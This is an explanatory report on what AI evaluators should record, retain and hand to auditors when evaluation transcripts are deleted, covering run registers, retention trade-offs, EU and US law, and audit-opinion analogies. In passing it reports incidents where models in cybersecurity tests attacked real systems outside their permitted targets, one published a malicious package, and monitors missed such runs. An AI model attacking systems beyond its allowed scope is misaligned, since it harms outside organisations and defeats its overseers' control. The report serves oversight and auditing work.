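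The model assumes that the agent weighs penalties carefully and responds to them as the provider intends, but a trained AI system may not behave that way. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change what an agent prefers to do, and that the agent may give up nothing by hiding a violation if it uses the provider's computers to do it. They also note that the same mechanisms apply to people, so an evaluator who expects more audits might take more care to keep bad runs out of the register.

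The condition about learning of an audit in advance is probably the easiest to meet. An outsider can pick runs to audit at random from the register after the runs have finished, when neither the model nor the evaluator can change what happened in them. The transcripts must still exist at that point, so an evaluator who intends to delete them should wait until after the selection and keep the selected ones.

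## What should be recorded when the transcript will not be kept?

An evaluator who plans to delete transcripts, whether for privacy, security or cost, can decide in advance what an auditor will still be able to find out. A good way to choose what to record is to list the questions an auditor is likely to ask and drop any field that doesn't help answer them. The harness can record most of these fields automatically, but a few require someone to read the transcript or count things in it before it is deleted.

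### A minimum record for each run

| What to record | Question it helps an auditor answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run number, start and end times, account used | Did the run take place, and is any run missing from the series? | Almost none, if the number doesn't reveal the client |
| Exact model version, and each safeguard's version and whether it was on | Did the evaluator test the system that the public got? | Security: the entry shows which accounts can use a model without its filters |
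| Harness, task and test-machine versions | Could a fault discovered later have affected this run? | Security: a descriptive task name can give away the test |
| Network permissions, the result of a connection test, and addresses contacted | Could the model reach outside systems, and did it? | Security and privacy: the addresses map the test network and may identify outsiders |
| Limits on time and tokens, and the amounts used | Did the model fail, or did it run out of time or tokens? | Almost none |
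| Original score, scoring method and any correction | Does the published result follow from the runs? | Almost none |
| Stop reason and error code | Did a fault end the run? | Privacy: a full error message can quote the transcript, so a code is safer |
| Number of any earlier run that this one repeats, and the reason | Did the evaluator keep trying until the score improved? | A little staff time |
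| Reviewers' exclusions, labels and approvals, with times and reasons | Did a person change the result after seeing it? | Privacy: a staff number can replace a name |
| Every access, export and deletion | Who could have copied or removed evidence? | Privacy of staff, and storage that grows with each access |

Storage is the smallest of these drawbacks. An entry with all these fields might take up 4 kilobytes and a long transcript about 5 megabytes, so 1,000 runs would need about 4 megabytes of metadata or 5 gigabytes of transcripts. The privacy and security risks are more serious, but an evaluator can reduce most of them by using codes in the log and storing the key separately.

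The log should contain the settings the harness used, which can differ from those the operator requested. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a request in ordinary language, chooses suitable benchmarks and runs them. In one example, the system found that TruthfulQA had no test portion, so it used the validation portion instead. The system logs such choices with its reasons. A log that contained only the benchmark's name would not have shown the substitution.

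Network permissions need similar care, since Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that some of their tests were offline. Before each run, the harness could try to reach an outside address and log whether the attempt succeeded. The check would take a second or two and would probably have exposed the mistake before the first attack.

### What to make before the deletion

The evaluator has to label the transcript, count its tool calls and compute its hash before it is discarded, because none of this can be done afterward.

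Labels should cover what metadata usually can't show, such as whether the model refused, cheated, misread the task or gave dangerous help. The evaluator should fix the rubric in advance, allow "unclear" as an answer, and log which person or model chose each label. It also helps to have two people label some of the runs independently and to keep both answers when they disagree, because nobody will be able to settle the disagreement later. The labels will cover only the questions in the rubric. If nobody asked whether the model tried to reach the internet, a run labelled "no cheating" could still include an attempt.

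Tool calls are more informative when the harness counts them by type. In UK AISI's study, the model B4 sent refusals through the submission tool. Counting how many submissions were distinct and how many had the format of a real answer would have helped an auditor rule out guessing, without revealing any of the text. Few of the refusals would have had that format, and probably few would have been distinct.

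The evaluator should compute a salted hash of each transcript when the run ends, so that an auditor can authenticate any copy found later. The evaluator should also keep a random sample of complete transcripts. Keeping 300 of 10,000 would take only about 1.5 gigabytes, but a sample this size would probably miss very rare events. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models attacked real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If one run in 10,000 contains an attack, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. The attacks also usually came late, often after hundreds of turns, so keeping only the start of each transcript would have missed most of them.

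The last record is the deletion entry. An entry for the run in the first section's example, under a 90-day retention rule, might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Item deleted | Transcript of run r-4471, 4.8 megabytes |
| Time | 2026-06-11 03:00:14 UTC |
| Deleted by | Nightly retention job, owned by the storage team |
| Reason | More than 90 days old |
| Rule | Evaluation retention policy, version 2, paragraph 4 |
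| Requests to preserve it | None open when the job ran |
| Records made first | Hash, labels and tool counts, all present |
| Other known copies | None. The provider's copy expired on 2026-04-11 |

The deletion log needs a much longer retention period than the transcripts. If both expire after 90 days, an auditor who arrives six months later will find neither the transcript nor an explanation of why it is missing. When a person deletes a transcript outside the normal schedule, someone with no stake in the result should approve the deletion, and the log entry should name both people.

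### What the published proposals ask for

None of the published proposals examined here covers the whole minimum record, largely because each has a different purpose. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to be able to reconstruct how they built, approved and released a model. *Evaluation Cards* is meant to help readers interpret published scores. A 2026 commentary in SC Media, an outlet for security professionals, proposes a "receipt" for each run so clients can later find out whether a fault affected their tests.

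| Proposal | What it asks for | What an auditor without transcripts would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Versions, settings, evaluation results, deployments, approvals and incidents, plus the retention policy | A deletion event, which is not among the event types they name, and details of each attempt |
| *Evaluation Cards* | What a benchmark measures, who reported each score, and the main settings | Runs that nobody published, and decisions made during testing |
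| SC Media | Harness version, network policy, permitted targets, model and safeguard settings, whether clients shared the environment, dates, and an identifier for the retained evidence | Scores, reruns and reviewers' decisions |

Ojewale and colleagues have also built a prototype, a free Python library that implements part of their design. A developer adds a few lines to a training script, and the library logs the start and end of training and the result of each evaluation. Another component logs hashes of the requests and replies that pass through a web service, with a short preview that the operator can redact. Managers use a command-line tool to enter approvals and exceptions into the same log. The wider design allows stricter "profiles" for particular uses, such as one that requires an approval before any deployment. An evaluator could write a similar profile that blocks deletion of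 a transcript until its hash, labels and counts have been recorded.

The design also lets an organisation share evidence without sharing content. It can publish a signed reference to a log entry with a few harmless fields, such as the model version and a file's hash. An outsider can then check that two companies' records refer to the same model. But the researchers acknowledge that such an audit trail shows the order of events, not what caused them.

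*Evaluation Cards* describes a reporting scheme based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The scheme gathers published results automatically and shows readers what is missing, because earlier schemes that relied on people filling in forms were not widely adopted. By design, it leaves out pilot runs, commitments made before testing and changes made partway through, which rarely appear in published documents. It refers readers to other methods for these, such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they start. Leaving these records out makes the scheme easier to adopt, but an auditor needs them to look for selective reporting.

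There is more evidence that evaluators omit basic fields than that they use the new proposals. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one field from a short list needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. Every result from tests of AI agents lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. When a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers filled in none of the basic fields and the outside evaluators filled in 16.6%. Evaluators may have recorded these settings privately, but readers can't check them.

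Shared formats are most likely to spread when software fills them in. Every Eval Ever, the common format that *Evaluation Cards* uses for its data on runs, has converters for Inspect and two other widely used evaluation tools. The collection includes about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, which shows that the format can hold many kinds of result. The project copied some of them from leaderboards, so the 30 organisations have not necessarily adopted the format. The project says it is working on integration with Hugging Face and is in contact with the British and American government institutes. Ojewale and colleagues do not report any organisation using their library, and they call for studies of how auditors and developers would work with such logs.

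### Between keeping everything and keeping only metadata

An evaluator can keep every transcript for a short period and then reduce it to the minimum record. This gives staff time to investigate anything odd and limits how long the full text is at risk of theft. But people often discover problems late, so a short period can lose evidence. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July 2026. Under a 90-day rule, it would have had no transcripts from before 25 April and might have lost evidence of the earliest incident. It found the fourth in August, about seven months after it happened, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Keeping transcripts for a year would have been enough for all four. An evaluator with 1,000 long runs a day would need about 1.8 terabytes to store a year of transcripts, which fits on one ordinary disk. The period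 could also start when the developer releases the model, since outsiders often notice problems only after that.

Evaluators worried about theft could encrypt the transcripts and store them with a third party. They could split the key into three shares, any two of which can open the files, then keep one share and give the others to the developer and the third party. No organisation could then read the transcripts alone or stop the other two from opening them.

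Finding a custodian that both sides trust is difficult. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", an outsider with access similar to an employee's, will be the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms in this role should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Such a conflict of interest would matter less for a custodian than for an evaluator, because a custodian with one share can't read the files, and an outsider with the hashes could tell if the custodian had altered them. The custodian could still lose the files or refuse to hand them over, so the evaluator might store a second copy elsewhere.

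Redaction removes the most sensitive passages, such as working attack code or personal data, and keeps the rest. But those passages are often the evidence an auditor needs, for example to find out whether a model gave dangerous help. Automatic redaction can also miss secrets, especially encoded ones. To reduce the loss of evidence, the evaluator can have an expert label each sensitive passage, then replace it with a note of its type, its length and the rule that required its removal. A second person should check a sample of the redacted transcripts before anybody deletes the originals.

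Even a well-redacted transcript may not be safe to share widely. Anthropic promised in July to release a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Claude published a malicious package, but said it could not yet release others without putting the affected organisations at risk. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping a redacted summary in the main log, with a pointer to a fuller log that fewer people can open. The pointer is useful only until the fuller log is deleted.

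A fourth option is to keep flagged runs longer than the others. This uses storage for the runs an auditor is most likely to want, but it depends on a monitor that can recognise them. Anthropic's monitor, for example, would probably have missed the malicious-package run. Irregular reports that in cybersecurity tests, most existing monitors flag legitimate attacks on practice targets. An evaluator can partly avoid both errors by flagging runs based on simple facts, such as a connection to an unexpected address, and by keeping a random sample of the unflagged runs.

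The log should also record why each run was kept, because an auditor estimating a rate has to weight flagged runs and randomly sampled runs differently.

These options work better together. For most tests, keeping complete transcripts under restricted access for a year, then keeping only the flagged runs and a random sample for longer, would cost little and preserve most of what an auditor needs. Deleting all transcripts immediately is easier to defend when they contain real people's data or working instructions for a weapon, but the labels made before deletion then need much more care.

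### A client's right to ask later

A company that builds tests may use the same environment for several clients, so a fault that one client finds can affect the others. This happened in 2026 with Irregular, which, according to ComplexDiscovery, operated the environments behind incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed. OpenAI describes tests that were supposed to be isolated but could reach the public internet because of a misconfiguration. Irregular says all its customers' disclosures concern the same underlying issue.

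The commentary in SC Media argues that contracts for AI testing should cover faults that affect more than one client. Most contracts require the evaluator to report an incident only if it involves the client's own data, accounts or tests. Under the proposed terms, the evaluator would have to notify a client of any serious fault in a configuration used in the client's runs, even if someone else's test revealed it. The client could also ask the evaluator to check all the client's past runs for the faulty configuration and report the result.

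To answer such a request, the evaluator needs a configuration identifier for every run and a dated history of what each configuration contained. Suppose an evaluator learns in September that one version of its network settings left tests connected to the internet between 3 March and 20 April, when a client had 1,000 runs. If the register contains only dates, any of the 1,000 may be affected, but with configuration identifiers the evaluator can narrow them to, say, 200. It might then find from the firewall log that only three of these contacted an outside address, and the client would know which transcripts to read and whom to warn.

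The check fails if the evaluator has deleted these records or never linked them. The commentary lists several ways this can happen: logs expire, the team that ran the test doesn't know which build it used, or somebody changes a setting without recording which runs used it. If the evaluator gives the client a receipt at the time of each run, the client can keep it for as long as it likes and later check the evaluator's answer against it.

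Evaluators could reasonably object that they would have to report every minor bug, and that the answers might expose other clients' work. Both problems seem manageable, because the duty to notify can be limited to serious faults in configurations that the client's runs used, and the answer needs to contain only the client's own run numbers. A harder problem is that the evaluator decides which faults are serious and has a commercial reason to play them down. The commentary cites no contract with such terms, so it is unclear whether evaluators would accept them.

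### What evaluators changed in 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and Irregular said much more about preventing attacks than about preserving evidence. On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Before each evaluation, they should verify that the test environment is isolated, let the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Prompts should state the permitted targets and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment that could be false. During a run, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

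Most of these steps could produce a useful record, such as the result of the isolation check, the exact limits in the prompt, and each alert. But the published practices set no minimum time for keeping these records or the transcripts. Anthropic also disclosed that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its transcripts after evaluations ended. In July, it had promised to expand its transcript monitoring, improve its investigation tools, and check its vendors more rigorously.

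Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the relevant logs, and says it is significantly expanding manual review of what models do. Its other changes are mostly plans. It intends to agree with clients to record each test's setup and assumptions more clearly, and to check before each run that invented company names don't match real websites. It also wants companies to agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident. It gives no retention period. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so any record that staff write by hand will probably have gaps.

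A dated record of the name check would have been useful in one test, where the invented target shared its name with a real website, which several models then attacked. Professor Alan Woodward told The Record that Irregular describes the cause in three ways, which imply a failed process, an unavoidable limitation and a website that appeared later. He added that repeating the check before each run would directly address only the last of these. If Irregular had logged when it checked the name, how it searched and what it found, a reader could compare the date of the check with the date the website was registered and rule out at least one explanation.

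The terms of outside access to evidence are also changing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic accepts that standards for this access are not yet settled. An agreement that gives an evaluator access to transcripts should require the company to keep them until the evaluator has finished, because a 90-day deletion rule could otherwise remove them before then.

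## What do law and auditing standards say about missing records?

A contract can require a company to keep transcripts until an outside evaluator has finished with them, but few laws do. Whether a company had to keep a transcript is a separate question from what a court or prosecutor may do if the company lost it, and from what an auditor may conclude without it. For example, if a company lawfully deletes every transcript, an auditor may still be unable to confirm its results.

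### Duties to keep records

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logging, but they cover AI systems in use, not tests of new models. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are mainly those used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or credit scoring (listed in Annex III), and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). The logs must help people notice risks and monitor how the system is working. For systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

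Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise (*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems, as the appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* explains. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, so neither article requires anyone to keep logs yet.

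The Act's "lifetime" requirement does not mean that a company must keep every log for as long as the system runs. Flux Point Studios, a technology vendor, points out that the Act sets no number of years for the lifetime and that the six-month minimum applies to the logs themselves. A company could therefore run a system for five years, log everything, and still comply with only the last six months of logs on file, if six months was long enough for the system's purpose.

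These articles will rarely help someone auditing an evaluation of a new model. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system until somebody builds it into one, and Article 2(8) exempts most testing before release from the Act. Even if the rule applied to evaluations, six months would have been too short for Anthropic's earliest known incident, which the company found about seven months after it happened.

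The Act's documentation rules are more likely to cover transcripts. Article 18 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, that documentation must include "test logs" and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The Act does not define a test log. A provider could reasonably argue that a table of settings and scores is enough, and a regulator could just as reasonably reply that nobody can check a test of an AI agent without seeing what the agent did. Until a regulator or court decides, it is unclear whether the rule covers transcripts.

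Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to evaluate them and document the results. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories agree to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years after release, and information gathered about serious incidents for at least five.

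The code also covers some transcripts. A signatory's report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any runs that materially affected its view of the risk. The AI Office can later ask for a larger random sample, which a developer could not supply if it had deleted all its transcripts. But the code doesn't appear to set a period for keeping the remaining transcripts. Five is also a small sample. If a model breaks the rules in 5% of runs, five random transcripts have only a 23% chance of including such a run (1 − 0.95⁵).

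California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty covers only what the developer redacted, so it can still delete a transcript that was never part of a published document.

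New York came closer to requiring the records an auditor needs. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep enough detail about specific tests and their results for someone else to repeat the testing procedure. They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and appear to have removed the record-keeping requirement. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

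| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | Minimum period | Does it cover evaluation transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Operating logs under their control | Six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including test logs | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Unclear |
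| EU code of practice | Developers that sign its safety chapter | Descriptions of evaluations and their results | Ten years after release | A few samples, and more on request |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers that redact published documents | The unredacted information | Five years | Only if the published document drew on them directly |

### What US prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over AI. The Department of Justice (2026) announced it as guidance for evaluating compliance programmes, which companies use to prevent and detect violations of the law. Prosecutors consider the quality of these programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms. The guidance came from a task force announced a month earlier. National Law Review's *The Implications of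 DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists advice on evaluating compliance measures among the task force's jobs.

The memorandum calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. The memorandum would therefore apply to a company that buys an AI agent as well as the laboratory that built it.

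Blanche asks prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the AI system did. For people, this means the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around the system's use. The suggested questions include whether independent staff can rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

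The memorandum uses zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine, asking whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. An evaluator can answer fairly easily if the harness saved the transcripts, since the provider's copy would only have been a backup. An evaluator without transcripts would have to rely on the run register, the firewall log and similar records. That may be reasonable for a test of arithmetic, but it would be much harder to defend for a test in which an agent tries to break into computers.

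*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the guidance's cover page, which states that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. A company therefore commits no offence under the guidance merely by having no transcripts. The memorandum also states that, under most laws, prosecutors can't treat a weak programme as proof of criminal intent, and that a company whose programme failed to prevent misconduct may still get credit for the programme. According to Smalley, detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it can count strongly in the company's favour.

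But a company under investigation has good reason to care what prosecutors ask, even if no statute requires a particular answer. It would struggle to show that it detected a problem early without dated alerts and a record of who responded to them. The guidance may therefore have more effect on which records companies keep than its disclaimer suggests.

The main uncertainty is how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted data to comply with privacy law. Robinson lists this as something to watch, and the task force may revise the guidance. A company can partly protect itself by writing down its reasons when it chooses a retention period, because reasons first given after an incident are much less convincing.

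### When a court may assume the worst

In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. A judge has to work through several questions before imposing any penalty under it:

1. Did the company have a duty to preserve the information? The duty normally starts when a company expects a lawsuit or reasonably should.
2. Did the company lose it by failing to take reasonable steps? The rule doesn't demand perfection.
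3. Can anyone restore it, or obtain a replacement from another source? If so, the rule provides no penalty.
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If it did, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, but no more than necessary.
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the evidence? Only then may the judge presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the company.

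Suppose an evaluator's retention job deletes a transcript on 11 June because it is 90 days old. In July, a website's owner learns that the model attacked the site and threatens to sue. The evaluator broke no duty if it had no reason in June to expect a claim. If the owner's letter had arrived on 1 June and nobody had paused the job, the judge could let the owner present evidence about the loss, but could not presume that the transcript was damaging. If an engineer had read the letter and then deleted the file by hand, the judge could infer intent and then make that presumption. The deletion log and the date of the letter distinguish the three cases.

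The committee that drafted the current rule, in force since 2015, reasoned that information lost through carelessness might have helped either side. This reasoning resembles the statistical distinction between random and non-random losses. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that even gross negligence is not enough for the presumption.

Automatic deletion may not excuse missing records once a lawsuit has begun. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, Google left employees to decide whether to save some internal chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In 2023, the judge found that Google had failed to preserve evidence, and the jury was allowed to infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. An evaluator with a short retention period could face the same problem if nobody knows how to stop the automatic deletion.

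According to the commentary on Mondaq, a company should decide who can suspend deletion, then test whether it can preserve the relevant AI records without preserving everything. This test is worth running on an evaluation archive, because a run's files may be spread across the harness, the provider and a partner. The author thinks that whether "We no longer have it" is a defensible answer depends on what the organisation did beforehand.

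Rule 37(e) covers lost records, so it doesn't help when a company never recorded a transcript. It also applies only between the parties to a civil case. Under US criminal law, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started, is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

An incomplete search can also lead to a legal challenge. Morrison Foerster's *Partial Compliance Is Not Compliance* describes a technology company that received a warrant for a user's data. Three days later, before the company had preserved the account, the user deleted it, and the data moved to a deletion queue. The company told the Justice Department that its standard tools had found no matching records. After the government asked for further searches, the company found some, and the government challenged whether it had complied with the warrant. Before reporting that a transcript is gone,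 an evaluator should therefore check the deletion queues and backups, and the report should say which tools the search used.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

Preserving logs is harder when they contain real people's conversations, as a copyright case against OpenAI shows. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing the company, partly over whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI normally removed chats within about 30 days after a user deleted them. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

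The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, so the surviving logs would make copying look rarer than it was. OpenAI called this speculation. Nobody could test the claim without the deleted chats, which is a strong reason to preserve at least a sample of them while the court decides.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had no part in the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June 2025. The order did not cover business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention, so no one could use it to learn what was in their conversations. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep what it had already preserved.

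The parties then disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. Conversations without any of the publishers' text were also relevant, because the two sides disagreed about how people normally use ChatGPT. An auditor who receives only the suspicious transcripts could make the same argument for a wider sample.

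In AI evaluations, this conflict should arise mainly when a test uses real conversations or a model has taken data from someone outside the test. In those cases, removing names and restricting access, as the court did, seems a better compromise than deleting everything or keeping everything open to staff.

### What a financial auditor does without the evidence

ISA 500, the international standard on evidence in financial audits, gives general guidance on which evidence is more reliable. Evidence from an independent source outside the company is usually more reliable than evidence from inside it. Internal records are more reliable if the company's controls over them work well. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that comes through someone else, and a document is better than a spoken statement.

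Under these standards, a usage log that the model provider sends straight to the auditor is better evidence than the same log forwarded by the evaluator, who could have edited it. An engineer's recollection that "nothing odd happened" is weak evidence. Auditors also ask managers to sign written statements about the accounts, but under the standards they cannot rely on those statements alone. An attestation that an evaluation was complete should be treated the same way.

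An auditor can still give a normal, "unmodified" opinion when a document is missing, if other sources provide enough evidence. If an invoice is gone, for example, the auditor can ask the supplier for a copy or look for the payment in the bank's records. If such alternatives don't provide enough evidence, the auditor follows another standard, ISA 705. US standards have similar categories of opinion.

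| Problem | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An error is material if it could reasonably influence people who rely on the accounts. In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor finds that the accounts as a whole are wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion because the missing evidence could hide errors that affect the accounts as a whole. A disclaimer doesn't imply wrongdoing, since an auditor may have to issue one after a fire has destroyed a company's records.

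If managers are withholding the evidence, the auditor should first ask them to lift the restriction and then tell the board. If the managers still refuse and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

### "The model passed its safety evaluation"

An auditor can apply these categories to an evaluation only after establishing what counts as passing. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the developer promised not to release a model that broke the rules in more than 10% of runs. If the 150 transcripts deleted on schedule were similar to the surviving ones, the true rate of rule-breaking is between about 4.8% and 9.8%, so the model appears to have passed.

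The provider's usage log also contained 12 sessions that the evaluator had not registered. If all 12 were genuine attempts and the model broke the rules in every one, the upper limit would rise to about 10.8% (109.5 ÷ 1,012), and the model might have failed. If the auditor can show, without any more transcripts, that at least ten of the 12 were connection tests, the upper limit falls back below 10%. The auditor could then give an unmodified opinion on this claim, as long as the metadata supports the assumption about the 150 scheduled deletions.

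If only five of the sessions can be explained, a qualified opinion would be fairer. The auditor might state that the model met the limit except for the possible effect of seven unregistered sessions, whose content is unknown. The auditor should also give the size of the exception, since readers will want to know that it could move the worst case no further than about 10.4%.

The answer changes if the developer claims that the model never attacked a system outside the test. One attack would make this false, and the auditor doesn't know what happened in up to 212 runs. If the firewall log is complete and shows no unexpected connections during any of them, it may be an adequate substitute for the transcripts. Without such a log, the auditor should disclaim an opinion on this claim, even while approving the one about the 10% limit.

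An adverse opinion requires positive evidence that the claim is wrong. If the provider's log showed ten complete evaluations and the developer had published only the best, the auditor could conclude that the published score was misleading, even without the transcripts of the other nine.

### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference between financial auditing and AI auditing is that financial auditors check accounts against an agreed set of rules. Two companies that follow the same accounting standard have to report a lease in much the same way. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, harnesses and limits. An auditor may confirm that a model passed a test but find that the test was too easy to support any conclusion about safety. No accepted standard sets how hard the test should have been.

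Materiality is also easier to judge in a financial audit than in a safety evaluation. An error of $5,000 rarely matters to a company with a billion dollars in revenue, so auditors can ignore small gaps. But if a safety evaluation is missing one run out of 1,000, that run may be the one in which the model attacked a real company.

Other evidence is also often easier to find in a financial audit than in an audit of an AI evaluation. When one company pays another, both companies and at least one bank record the payment. Under zero data retention, a provider's usage log can show that a model replied but not what it wrote.

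Financial auditors are licensed, must be independent of their clients, and can lose their licences for bad work. They must also keep their working papers, for seven years in the case of US listed companies. AI evaluators are not licensed, and no general rule sets how long they must keep the transcripts behind a published report. Some also work on terms that an accountant would consider a serious threat to independence. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had the power to block METR's reports, which an accountant would consider a threat even if the companies never used it.

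Accountants use a standard called ISAE 3000 to check claims other than financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions figures. They can offer either "reasonable" assurance or weaker "limited" assurance, in which they typically report that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is wrong. This standard would be a closer model for AI evaluations than a financial audit. But the accountant first has to establish that suitable criteria exist and that the necessary evidence is likely to be available. An evaluator who deletes all the transcripts before hiring an accountant may not meet the second condition. Limited assurance would also be easy to misread, because an accountant who sees only metadata would have little chance of noticing that a model cheated.

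A bad audit opinion also has weaker consequences for an AI developer than for a listed company. The US securities regulator generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so the company has a strong incentive to find the missing records. No comparable rule stops a developer from releasing a model after an auditor has declined to say whether it passed.
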